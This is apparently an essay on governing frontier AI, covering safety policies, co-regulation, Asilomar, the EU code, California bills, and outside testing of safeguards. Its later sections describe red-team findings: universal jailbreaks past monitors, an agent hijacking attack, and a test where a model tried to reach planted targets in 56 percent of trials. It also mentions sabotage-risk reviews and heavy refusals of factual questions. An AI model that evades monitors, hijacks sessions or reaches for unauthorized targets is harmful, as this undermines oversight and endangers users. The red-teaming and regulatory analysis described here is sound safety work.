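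An invented example shows when this argument works. Suppose five developers each have a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster in a given year. The chance of at least one disaster is 41 percent. If one developer stops, it falls to 34 percent. But its customers and engineers may move to the other four, which may hurry to win more of them. If that raises each one's risk from 10 percent to a little over 12 percent, the pause has no benefit. Nobody has measured whether rivals would respond this way, and the conclusion suits Anthropic commercially.

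Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons when it announced the change. It had hoped that a model crossing a danger threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but the thresholds proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests could not show that the risk was high either, and by the time a laboratory trial was finished, more powerful models were available. Federal politics had also shifted towards competition and growth. Some of the strictest safeguards, such as security against the most capable state hackers, looked impossible for one company to achieve alone.

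The old policy had some success. It led Anthropic to develop better filters for dangerous content, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months. Anthropic introduced the safeguards for its third level in May 2025 at what it considered a reasonable cost, and it has promised to maintain them whatever its rivals do. It now presents stricter measures as recommendations for the whole industry. It also publishes nonbinding safety goals and issues a risk report on its models every three to six months.

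In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund argue that the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. An actual pause would have been a believable warning because it required a sacrifice from the company, and it might have prompted others to act. A warning would have less effect if the company reported that the risk was too high but released the model anyway. They also worry that other developers will weaken their own promises without becoming more open in return.

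But the old pledge was weaker than many people believed. A footnote in a later version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same danger threshold without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund criticise the company for not correcting the impression that its pledge was binding. They also point out that the old policy discouraged the company from admitting that a model had crossed a threshold, since this would have triggered expensive measures or a pause. On balance, they prefer that the company honestly state its limits rather than make a promise it would probably not have kept.

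They still think that Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it releases very capable models. They also object that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress. In April 2026 the company partly addressed this by letting its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee it, request outside reviews of the risk reports and approve the reviewers. Anthropic also clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought appropriate.

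The argument about competitors applies to some precautions more than others. If a developer cuts off live internet access during training, its models are less likely to break into other people's servers, even if no rival does the same. That protection is worth having unless the resulting delay pushes a lot of work to less careful companies. But most of the value of a long pause in building more powerful models depends on others pausing too.

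Williams and Freund conclude that if the problem is collective, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. According to the policy, the best solution is probably for third parties to oversee all the leading developers and judge whether their safety arguments are adequate. These overseers would need much of the knowledge that the legislature in the network example lacked.

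## Rules drafted jointly by companies, officials and outside experts

A legislature that lacks the engineers' knowledge can ask them to help write the rule. In the network example, they could have warned legislators that one popular website on the approved list would let a model reach almost anywhere. But the engineers work for the companies the rule will bind, and they might talk legislators into a rule that costs those companies very little. One remedy is to bring in people who work for neither the companies nor the government.

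### A third seat at the table

The best-known theory of such arrangements is in Ayres and Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992). The book starts with an example by the political scientist John Scholz, in which a government agency regulates a firm that emits sulphur. The firm can cooperate and look for the best way to reduce its pollution, or it can evade the rules where possible. The agency can be flexible about minor violations, or it can enforce every rule strictly. The table shows how much sulphur the firm removes each year and what this costs it.

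| | Flexible agency | Strict agency |
|---|---|---|
| Firm cooperates | 100 tons, $2 million | 125 tons, $4 million |
| Firm evades | 50 tons, $1 million | 75 tons, $3 million |

In any single year, the firm saves $1 million by evading and the agency gets another 25 tons removed by being strict, whatever the other side does. If both follow these incentives, the firm removes 75 tons for $3 million, although both would prefer 100 tons for $2 million.

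The agency and the firm can reach the better result if they deal with each other year after year. The agency stays flexible while the firm cooperates, turns strict for a year after any evasion, and then becomes flexible again. A firm that evades once saves $1 million, but if it cooperates again the next year, it pays $4 million instead of $2 million. Evasion is therefore worthwhile only if the firm values next year's money less than half as much as this year's.

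This arrangement needs an agency that knows the firm well and is free to use its judgement, but both conditions make it easier for the firm to win the agency over. Ayres and Braithwaite describe a captured agency as one that gives weight to the firm's costs as well as to the public's benefits. Suppose removing 25 tons is worth $1 million to the public. If the agency gives the firm's costs more than a third of the total weight, it would rather tolerate evasion than punish it, so the firm can evade every year and remove only 50 tons.

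Governments can make regulatory capture harder by giving officials narrow rules and little discretion, but then officials cannot reward a firm for finding a better solution. Ayres and Braithwaite propose keeping the discretion and adding a public-interest group as a third party, an arrangement they call tripartism. The group gets all the information the regulator has and takes part in its negotiations with the firm. It can also take the firm to court if the regulator fails to act, so a captured regulator can no longer guarantee that the firm will go unpunished.

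Workplace safety is their simplest example. A union's safety representative would accompany the government inspector around the factory, attend the meeting with managers afterwards and receive a copy of the report. If the inspector left a dangerous machine running, the representative could start the enforcement action instead. Most Australian states had recently introduced similar reforms.

The third party can act in its own interest. The union defends its own members, and Ayres and Braithwaite suggest that an association of car rental firms might be a good watchdog over car quality. But the third party needs expertise and some power of its own. They warn that tripartism will fail where the weaker party has neither, and they want the state to pay for technical consultants if necessary.

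A company could capture the third party too, by funding the group, hiring its staff or flattering its leaders with private briefings. A fourth group could watch the third, but then somebody would have to watch the fourth. Ayres and Braithwaite borrow an answer from economics. A shop with no competitors may still keep its prices low if a rival could easily open next door. Similarly, they argue, a public-interest group's leaders will be wary of cosy deals if other groups can see the terms and compete for the seat.

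*Self‐interest and responsive regulation* argues that Ayres and Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* underestimates how many subtle ways interest groups have of influencing regulation. Competition for the seat also requires several qualified candidates, but only a few organisations can test an advanced AI model thoroughly, and they rely on developers for access. A developer that won one of them over might therefore not face another for some time.

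Ayres and Braithwaite designed the simple version, in which one outside group joins companies and officials, for enforcing existing rules. They say writing new rules would need wider participation.

### What happened when American agencies negotiated

American federal agencies normally write a draft rule, publish it for comment and then issue the final version. They have also tried negotiated rulemaking, in which an agency first convenes a committee of companies, trade associations, citizens' groups and its own staff to try to agree on the draft. Supporters hoped this would bring faster rules, fewer lawsuits and more creative solutions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Negotiated Rulemaking*.

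Congress approved negotiated rulemaking in 1990. The law suggests limiting the committee to 25 members and lets anyone who feels unrepresented apply for a seat (Schuck and Kochevar, *Reg Neg Redux*, 2014). The agency can reject what the committee agrees on, and it must still publish the draft for comment.

The legal scholar Cary Coglianese found that public records did not support two claims made in enthusiastic early reports on jointly drafted rules. The claims, from a federal review, were that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had saved up to 18 months on a rule and that lawsuits had fallen from 80 percent of its rules to 20 percent.

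The estimate of time saved relied on four negotiated rules. Coglianese (1997), in *Assessing Consensus*, found that all twelve the EPA had finished took 2.8 years on average, compared with 3.0 years for a group of the agency's more substantial rules. If the EPA had issued the three negotiated rules still pending at the end of 1996, the average would have risen to 3.1 years. The work was also more intense, because committee members had to attend long meetings while holding other jobs.

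No study supported the figure of 80 percent for lawsuits. Former EPA staff told Coglianese it came from a rough guess. He found lawsuits against 26 percent of the rules the EPA issued between 1987 and 1991, and 35 percent of its significant rules under two major laws. Six of the twelve negotiated rules went to court.

Twelve rules are too few to show that negotiation causes lawsuits. If each rule had a 35 percent chance of being challenged, six or more would be challenged about one time in five by luck alone. But if the true rate were 20 percent, as the federal review claimed, the chance of six or more challenges would be only about 2 percent.

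Negotiated rules can still be challenged in court, as the EPA's rule on cleaner petrol was. Carmakers, oil companies, producers of renewable fuel and environmental groups negotiated a draft that one trade publication called nearly litigation-proof. Several oil companies sued anyway, mostly over details of the final text. An association of about 200 tanker-truck companies also sued. It had no representative on the negotiating committee and discovered that its members could be liable for the fuel they carried. The EPA agreed to revise the rule.

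Drivers then complained of headaches and dizziness from an additive that refiners used to meet the new standard, and the additive later appeared in groundwater. The committee represented the organised interests fairly well, but their agreement did not guarantee that the fuel would be harmless.

Philip Harter, the lawyer who had worked out the procedure in detail in 1982, replied to Coglianese's article in the same issue of the Duke Law Journal, the *Twenty-Eighth Annual Administrative Law Issue* (1997). He called the findings "meaningless" and argued that dates from official notices made negotiation look slower than it was, because some agencies had published proposals long before deciding to negotiate. Coglianese answered that he had counted only from when an agency announced it would negotiate.

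Harter had a better point about a rule on leaks from chemical plants. The committee had finished its work, but Congress then changed the underlying law and the EPA folded the rule into a larger one. Coglianese accepted this but added that new laws delay ordinary rules too. Harter later argued that negotiation produced better rules, and Coglianese replied in *Assessing the Advocacy of Negotiated Rulemaking* (2001) that Harter had no credible evidence of this.

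Schuck and Kochevar raise a more serious problem with the comparison, which is that agencies may choose negotiation for rules that would otherwise have taken even longer or attracted even more lawsuits. Coglianese looked for such a bias and did not find one, but no agency assigned its rules to the two procedures at random. Schuck is not a neutral judge either, since he had proposed regulatory bargaining in 1979.

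Other critics dislike the procedure even if it works. After studying how the EPA and its committee bargained over standards for wood stoves, the law professor William Funk complained that in a negotiation "the facts don't matter as long as everyone is happy". Schuck and Kochevar think public comments and the courts can catch a rule that ignores the facts. They also argue that companies influence ordinary rules too, and that a committee at least makes their influence visible.

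They recommend negotiation when an agency can easily identify the parties, the parties are likely to make concessions, and the ordinary procedure has stalled. Network access during training only partly meets the first condition. Officials could invite the leading developers, but anyone with a computer could be the person whose server a model might break into. Someone would have to represent these potential victims without having been chosen by them.

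### How biologists made rules for their own experiments

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put genes from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in hamsters, and other scientists worried that the altered bacteria might infect people, so Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on certain kinds of recombinant DNA research until they had discussed the risks. Two of the signers, Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, had helped invent the technique.

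About 140 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA research. Most were molecular biologists, but the organisers also invited lawyers and journalists. The biologists disagreed about how dangerous the research was, and many disliked the idea of limits on their own work. On the last evening, the lawyers explained that a laboratory might have to pay damages if its bacteria made someone ill. The organisers wrote a statement overnight, and almost everyone voted for it the next morning.

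The statement matched precautions to the estimated risk. Scientists could do the safest experiments on an ordinary laboratory bench, but they would need special rooms for riskier ones and would postpone a few. The statement also adopted a suggestion the biologist Sydney Brenner had pressed at the meeting, that scientists could use bacteria too weak to live outside the laboratory, in addition to building stronger physical barriers.

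The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, turned the statement into detailed guidelines. Scientists protested that an early draft was too lax, and the agency's director held a public hearing in February 1976 before issuing the final version that June. It defined four levels of physical containment, from P1, which required little more than good laboratory practice, to P4, which required airlocks and sealed cabinets. It also defined levels of biological containment, the second of which required bacteria so weak that no more than about one in 100 million could survive outside the laboratory. Scientists who used weaker bacteria could often work at a lower level of physical containment.

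Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama at Birmingham made the weaker bacteria that the rules required. He removed the ability of *E. coli* to produce a substance needed for its cell wall, expecting it to burst without a supply from the laboratory. Some of the bacteria survived by wrapping themselves in a protective slime, so he had to disable that as well. An official could have written the requirement for weak bacteria, but only someone who worked with them would have found out about the slime. Curtiss named the strain chi-1776, after the year of American independence, and the NIH approved it in 1976. Other scientists found it slow and awkward to grow.

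### What the guidelines cost insulin research

In the 1970s, diabetics injected insulin from pigs and cattle, and several teams hoped to make human insulin in bacteria. In early 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, copied the rat insulin gene using a plasmid, a small loop of DNA that carries genes into bacteria. The NIH had not yet certified this plasmid. The team destroyed its work and repeated it with an approved plasmid, and the episode later led to questions in the US Senate.

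The guidelines required Walter Gilbert's team at Harvard to use a P4 laboratory for its work on the human gene, so in September 1978 the scientists flew to Porton Down, a British military research centre. They worked there for weeks in protective clothing, then discovered that rat DNA had contaminated their samples.

That same month, Genentech and its partners announced that they had made human insulin in bacteria. They had built the gene from chemicals instead of taking it from human cells, so the strictest containment requirements did not apply. As a private company, Genentech was also not bound by the guidelines, though it said it followed them. Human insulin went on sale in 1982.

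The guidelines took up the university teams' time and money, but they did not clearly delay the medicine, since another method succeeded. They may have done more harm to ordinary research, which is less well documented. The NIH relaxed the guidelines from the end of the 1970s as experience suggested that most of the experiments were much safer than scientists had feared. It could do this without a vote in Congress because the rules were guidelines, not a statute.

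Asilomar succeeded partly because of conditions that AI developers don't share. Most of the scientists depended on the same public funder, which could withdraw its grants from anyone who ignored the guidelines. Few of them had a product to sell. The scientists also limited the discussion to laboratory accidents, setting aside biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. This made it easier to reach agreement in three and a half days, but it also meant that biologists decided which risks the public should worry about.

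### The Cambridge panel

In 1976 Harvard was planning a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Some of its own biologists opposed the plan, and the city's mayor, Alfred Vellucci, called a public hearing where residents could ask questions. In July the city council asked Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to suspend P3 experiments for three months, and it later extended the suspension.

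The city manager appointed a panel of residents to advise on next steps. They included a nurse, an engineer and a former mayor who ran a heating oil business, and none did recombinant DNA research. The panel spent more than 100 hours on the subject, hearing scientists on both sides, visiting laboratories and staging a mock trial in which each side questioned the other.

In January 1977 the panel unanimously recommended that the research go ahead under the federal guidelines, with some additions. Laboratories would have to use specially weakened bacteria in P3 experiments, check that their strains had not picked up unexpected resistance to antibiotics, and look for signs that organisms had escaped. The panel also wanted a city committee to oversee the work. In February the council enacted most of these recommendations in a law that, unlike the federal guidelines, covered private companies.

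The panel's members had no expertise and no organisation behind them, which made them the kind of third party that Ayres and Braithwaite would later warn about. They made up for this with time, access to scientists who disagreed with one another, and a council that could keep the research on hold until they had finished. They left the technical design of the laboratories largely alone and added checks on whether the existing precautions worked.

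It is harder to say whether the additions made anyone safer, because the experiments proved less dangerous than the panel had feared. But the additions did settle the argument. Biotechnology companies later opened in Cambridge, where they knew what the law required and, unlike companies elsewhere, didn't have to wonder whether their town would have a similar fight.

A similar panel could examine web access during AI training. Its members would not know which tasks need the web, but they could hear from the training engineers and from security specialists who doubted the engineers. The panel could then accept the engineers' design and require the developer to report every attempt to contact a forbidden computer. The panel would need a government willing to pause the training for six months, and the developer's competitors might be in another country, where the pause would not apply.

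### The EU's code for general-purpose AI

The European Union has run the largest exercise of this kind for AI. Its AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, sets duties for companies that provide general-purpose models, and further duties for the most capable ones. The law describes these duties broadly and leaves the details to a code of practice. For example, it requires a provider to assess and reduce "systemic risks" but does not specify what a good assessment would contain.

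The European Commission's AI Office organised the process, and thirteen independent experts led the drafting as chairs and vice-chairs. Most were academics or policy researchers, and Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical measures to reduce risk. Nearly 1,000 people joined the first meeting in September 2024, including developers, smaller companies, authors' and publishers' organisations, civil society groups and researchers.

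The chairs published three drafts, in November, December and March. After each one, participants had a few weeks at most to comment in writing, and the chairs discussed the draft with them in online meetings. The chairs then decided what to change without needing the participants to agree, so they avoided the long search for consensus that American negotiated rulemaking involves. But participants whose comments had no effect could rarely learn why.

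The first draft of the safety and security chapter listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks that a provider would have to examine. The third draft moved it to a list of further risks to consider, leaving four that every provider of a highly capable model must assess: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act objected that the chairs were making protections optional when the law had intended them to be compulsory.

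The chairs also shortened the chapter, reducing the safety commitments for providers of the most capable models from sixteen in the third draft to ten in the final version, partly by merging some. A provider must write a safety framework, decide in advance what level of risk it will accept, and give the AI Office a report on each model before release. It must also report serious incidents, within two days if critical infrastructure is seriously disrupted. The final version keeps the commitment to outside evaluation, with exceptions.

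Much of this resembles what the leading developers already did or had said they would do, which made the code easier for them to sign and carry out. But the drafters may have written down the industry's habits instead of asking what an adequate precaution would be. The published drafts do not show whether they did, since a provider may have adopted a practice because it was sensible.

### Who had the drafters' attention

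The AI Office invited developers to separate workshops with the chairs, in addition to the meetings open to everyone. In 2025 the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that this gave large technology companies privileged access, while other participants had to compete for a few minutes in crowded online sessions. Organisations of authors and publishers made similar complaints, mainly about the copyright chapter.

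The AI Office held the workshops because only the developers could say whether a proposed test was feasible or how long it would take, and they might not have said so in front of their competitors. By Ayres and Braithwaite's standard, though, the public-interest groups lacked two of the three powers of a full third party. They were excluded from some of the most important discussions, and they have no right to enforce the code if the Commission does not. The AI Office could have let a few of these groups attend the workshops under an agreement to protect trade secrets.

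The companies had privileged access but did not get everything they wanted. The final code appeared on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the legal deadline and three weeks before the duties took effect. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the AI Act. More than two dozen companies signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

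Providers must comply with the AI Act whether or not they sign the code. A signatory can point to the code as evidence that it complies, while a company that hasn't signed, such as Meta, has to convince the Commission by other means. The AI Office promised that during the first year it would work with signatories that had not yet put every commitment into practice. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models on the market before August 2025, providers have until August 2027 to comply.

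The code's value will depend on how critically the AI Office reads the providers' reports. A company can write a long safety framework that satisfies every commitment only on paper, as BAE Systems did with its safety case for the Nimrod aircraft. The office would have to question the reports as a hostile engineer would, and it competes with developers to hire people who can do that.

### Two attempts in California

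Two California bills can be roughly compared because the same state senator, Scott Wiener, wrote both on the same subject within two years. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, in September 2024 and signed the second, SB 53, exactly a year later.

SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. Wiener worked on it with three advocacy groups, including the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. In the summer of 2024 Anthropic proposed amendments, and Wiener accepted several. He dropped plans for a new state agency for advanced models and narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Anthropic then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed it.

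In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill covered models based only on their size and cost, not on whether they would be used in risky settings. He asked three experts to help design something better: the computer scientists Fei-Fei Li and Jennifer Chayes, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former state supreme court justice. Their working group published a draft in March 2025, took comments and finished in June. It recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices, that the state collect incident reports and protect employees who report dangers, and that outsiders verify companies' claims.

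Wiener rewrote SB 53 to follow much of this advice. The table compares the bill that Newsom vetoed with the law he signed.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan, with redactions allowed | Required | Required |
| Ability to shut the model down | Required | Not required |
| Release of a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Forbidden | No such ban |
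| Yearly outside audit | Required from 2026 | Not required |
| Report of a safety incident | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Protection for employees who report dangers | Yes | Yes |
| Largest fine | A share of the cost of the computing power for training, starting at 10 percent | $1 million per violation |

The main duties in SB 53 apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so start-ups had less reason to fight it. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed. OpenAI and Meta did not campaign against it as they had against SB 1047.

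Expert advice may not be the reason SB 53 succeeded where pressure had failed, because SB 53 also requires much less than the first bill. It removes the provisions that could have stopped a release, and a $1 million fine is small for a company with billions in revenue. A developer that had fought the first bill might have accepted the second without any working group. By 2025 most leading developers had also published their own safety frameworks and were about to sign the EU's code, so the new law required little that they had not already promised.

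Politics had also changed. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws from a federal bill, and supporters of state laws could point to Congress's failure to pass its own AI law. Newsom had chosen the working group himself, so he could sign a bill that followed its advice without seeming to reverse his veto, regardless of how much the advice had improved the law.

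The working group was not fully independent either. All three leaders were distinguished experts, but Li had publicly opposed SB 1047 and had founded an AI company, World Labs. Nobody on the panel mainly represented people whom an accident might harm. Wiener also greatly weakened one of the group's recommendations before SB 53 reached the governor. A July 2025 version of the bill would have required outside audits from 2030, but he removed that requirement in September, shortly before the final vote.

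### Who would check the verifiers

Two other California bills addressed outside verification. SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, proposed private bodies that would certify AI models. The attorney general would license each body after examining its plan for judging risks and staying independent of the industry. In the original version, a developer with a certified model could use the certificate as a defence if someone sued over an injury or damaged property.

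That would give developers a strong reason to seek certification, and several competing bodies could develop better tests than one government office. But developers would choose their own certifiers, so if one body rejected a training method that allowed live web access, a developer could use another that approved it. The attorney general could withdraw a licence, but probably only after something had gone wrong, and by then a person harmed by a certified model might have lost the chance to be compensated.

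AB 1405, a bill by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would set rules on conflicts of interest for auditors of AI systems, give the public a way to report their misconduct, and require them to register with the state. Registration would let a rival or a former employee see who had approved a system and challenge the work, though it would not show that the auditor was competent.

The two bills correspond to different parts of Ayres and Braithwaite's answer to regulatory capture. SB 813 relies on competition between verifiers, but developers choose which one to use. AB 1405 makes it easier for outsiders to contest an auditor's position, but gives them no part in the audit. A state could combine the two approaches by letting a public body assign a certifier to each developer and publish the certifier's reasons. Developers would still have to give the certifier enough access to find problems.

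## Outside testing followed by repair inside the company

Giving outside testers access helps most while the developer can still change the design. The testers can look for weaknesses in a draft safeguard, the developer's engineers can repair or redesign it, and the testers can then attack the new version. The engineers remain responsible for the safeguard, and the testers don't have to know how to build one.

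In the network example, the engineers might give a security specialist a draft list of approved websites, the filter that enforces it, and a test model. The specialist finds that one approved site will pass messages on to almost any computer. The engineers could remove that site, but if the specialist keeps finding others like it, the list itself is the problem, and the engineers might replace it with the archivist's stored copy of the web. The specialist then attacks the stored copy and might find a hole in the software that updates it. Each round takes the engineers time, so they eventually have to decide that the remaining weaknesses are rare enough or hard enough to exploit that they can accept them.

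### What each side has to disclose

A specialist who learns only that an attack failed can't tell whether it nearly worked. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the company avoided this problem with government testers. It showed them its filters' scores, the design of its safeguards, its detailed content rules and the weaknesses it already knew about. It also gave them access to versions of the model with different levels of protection, so they could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then adapt it to stronger safeguards.

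Testers have to describe an attack precisely enough for engineers to reproduce it, and say how often it works. An attack that succeeds half the time has a one-in-eight chance of failing three times in a row, even if nobody has repaired anything. The more rarely an attack succeeds, the more trials engineers need to confirm that a repair worked.

Testers also have to report how hard they tried. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that they state what claim the test was meant to support, which version of the system they tested, and how much time and computing they used. In one of AISI's tests of hacking ability, letting models process ten times as much text improved their results by up to 59 percent, and results were still improving at the largest amount tested. A report that testers found no way past a safeguard therefore means little unless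 readers know how much time and computing the testers used.

### The work of AISI and CAISI in 2025

In 2024 the American institute that later became CAISI signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), said the institute would work with its British counterpart to give both companies feedback on possible safety improvements. Both companies published accounts of the results in September 2025.

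OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes how AISI tested OpenAI's protections against biological misuse. The testers started in May and continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, meeting OpenAI's staff about once a week. They had prototypes of the safeguards, OpenAI's internal policy on biological misuse, and a model that would answer harmful requests. They could also read the written reasoning of the AI monitors that look for such requests. OpenAI switched off some protections, including the system that bans suspicious accounts, so that the testers could examine one part at a time. AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses.

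CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on a user's behalf. Its team found two security flaws but at first thought other protections made them useless to an attacker. The team then combined conventional hacking with methods for misleading an AI agent, and built an attack that worked about half the time. A skilled attacker could have controlled the computers the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. A team that knew only conventional security might have stopped after concluding that the flaws were useless.

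Anthropic gave both institutes several early versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, the message filters described earlier. Its staff were in daily contact with the institutes at critical times. The table shows some of what the institutes found at the two companies.

| Testers | Weakness | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Two flaws that could give an attacker control of a ChatGPT Agent session | OpenAI repaired them within one business day |
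| AISI | Universal jailbreaks that got past OpenAI's monitors | OpenAI strengthened the monitors and measured them against these attacks |
| AISI | Product settings that let harmful content avoid OpenAI's checks | OpenAI changed the settings |
| AISI and CAISI | Disguised requests that Anthropic's filters didn't recognise | Anthropic improved the filters |
| AISI and CAISI | A universal jailbreak that revealed a whole class of weakness | Anthropic restructured its safeguards |

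Anthropic could have dealt with the last weakness more quickly by blocking only the one attack, but similar attacks would probably still have worked. The outsiders supplied the evidence that the safeguard had failed, and the engineers, who knew why it had failed, could see that the design needed to change.

Nearly all these details come from the companies, which chose what to publish. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that both companies gave the institute the access it needed, and NIST (2025) repeats that CAISI's research led to concrete improvements. Neither institute published measurements of the safeguards before and after the repairs, but OpenAI reports AISI's view that the safeguards became substantially stronger. By the end, developing a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that OpenAI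 would probably have banned a real attacker before they succeeded, although one with many accounts might have lasted longer.

### Why one round is not enough

Safeguards have improved since the institutes began testing them. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time UK AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase. But UK AISI found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested, and only some models and kinds of request had become harder to attack.

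The same thing happened with later models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes several rounds in which AISI tested the model's safeguards and OpenAI improved them. In every round, AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking requests, often within hours, and these jailbreaks seemed to leave the model's abilities intact. OpenAI worked to block each one, but AISI expected further testing to find similar attacks.

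OpenAI had already used more than 700,000 hours of processor time to search for such attacks. With OpenAI's best attack, the model could solve 10 percent of a set of hacking tasks despite the safeguards. After repairs, it could solve none. The engineers had stopped one attack, but AISI's success shows how little that reveals about the next one. However, AISI could see the monitor's reasoning and other information that criminals would not have, so a criminal would probably have needed longer.

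A developer can estimate how many flaws remain by having two teams test the same version separately. Suppose one team finds 12 flaws and the other finds 10, with 4 in common. The second team found a third of the first team's flaws, so its 10 flaws are probably about a third of the total, which would be about 30. The teams have found 18 between them, leaving about 12. In general, if the teams find *a* and *b* flaws with *c* in common, the estimated total is *ab*/*c*.

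Biologists use this method to count fish in a lake. When it is used to count flaws, the estimate can be too low if both teams have similar training and use the same techniques, because they will tend to find the same flaws. With 8 flaws in common instead of 4, the estimated total would be 15, with only one left to find, even if a different technique would reveal many more. A developer that wants a useful estimate therefore needs testers with different backgrounds. It also has to leave the flaws in place until both teams have finished, which delays repairs.

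Each attack also remains useful after the repair. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company keeps past jailbreaks as regression tests, rerunning them on new versions in case a later change has undone a repair. It also built a test from the Hugging Face break-in, using very difficult hacking tasks and placing tempting targets in the surrounding system. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach these targets in 56 percent of trials. Astra never did, although it may have recognised the trap. This test is close to the one the network example calls for.

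### When the tester is a rival

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models with some outer filters relaxed. The certification company AI CERTs dates the work to June and July, and both companies published their results in August. Anthropic judged OpenAI's o3 at least as well behaved as its own models, but found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing to help with harmful requests. OpenAI found that Claude models were good at prioritizing a developer's instructions over a user's. In a test of factual accuracy, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 percent of the questions, while OpenAI's models answered more and made more mistakes.

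A rival company has expertise and computing power that few other outsiders can match. It also has a commercial reason to find faults and to exaggerate them. When two rivals test each other's models, exaggeration is discouraged because each knows that the other is about to publish too, but the arrangement could also tempt both to go easy on each other. The comparison was also inexact, because each company knew much better how to get good results from its own models.

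The exercise is hard to link to any particular repair. OpenAI said GPT-5 had improved on several of the problems, including excessive flattery and help with misuse. But it released GPT-5 in early August, only weeks after the tests, so most of that work must already have been under way. The two companies were also testing finished models, whereas AISI had examined prototypes of safeguards. A developer would be reluctant to show a competitor as much as it showed AISI.

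### Criticising an argument

Outsiders can also test a developer's argument that its model is safe. In October 2025 Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 might sabotage the company's work or its safeguards, together with a review by METR. Anthropic had concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR agreed with the conclusion but disagreed with parts of the argument. In early 2026 it responded in much the same way to a report on Claude Opus 4.6.

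A weak argument for a true conclusion is still a problem, because the developer will probably reuse it. For example, a developer might argue that a model is safe because it behaved well in tests and wasn't skilled enough to hide bad intentions. If the next model is more skilled, good behaviour in tests will be weaker evidence that it is safe. A reviewer who points this out early gives the developer time to collect better evidence.

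A review of gpt-oss, a model whose weights OpenAI published in 2025, led to clearer changes. Anyone would be able to retrain the model for harmful purposes, so OpenAI's staff did this to see how dangerous it could become. Few outsiders had the equipment to repeat such large experiments, so OpenAI says it gave outside reviewers its methods and results and spent several weeks collecting their recommendations. It changed the retraining process in response. It also published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others, so readers could judge those reasons.

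### Flaws reported by people without an agreement

Most people who find a flaw in an AI model have no agreement with its developer. A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay such people for reporting flaws privately. Anthropic says public bounties bring in many varied reports, while specialist teams are better at finding complicated weaknesses. In February 2025, it invited the public to attack a demonstration of its Constitutional Classifiers, which had withstood an earlier private contest. Four participants got through all eight levels of the demonstration, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid $55,000 in total.

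Bounties cover only the flaws that a company has decided to pay for. Someone who notices that a model gives worse medical advice to one ethnic group may have nowhere to report it. Researchers who attack a model without permission may also break the company's terms of use, lose their accounts, or even be sued. The US Department of Justice said in 2022 that it would not prosecute good-faith security research under the main federal law against hacking. But companies can still sue, and the policy may not cover studies of bias, which are not security research in the usual sense.

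Shayne Longpre and more than thirty colleagues proposed a remedy in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). Researchers would report flaws on a standard form and follow agreed rules about what they may do. Developers would accept reports about many kinds of flaw and promise not to punish researchers who followed the rules. A shared centre would pass each report to every company it might concern, because an attack on one developer's model often works on others. Software companies have used such a centre since 1988, when the CERT Coordination Center opened at Carnegie Mellon University after a self-copying program disrupted the early internet.

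Reporting of this kind already works when both sides cooperate. In 2023, researchers found they could make ChatGPT output parts of its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing. Under the proposal, the researchers would have known in advance that OpenAI would not sue them, and other developers could have checked their own models during those 90 days.

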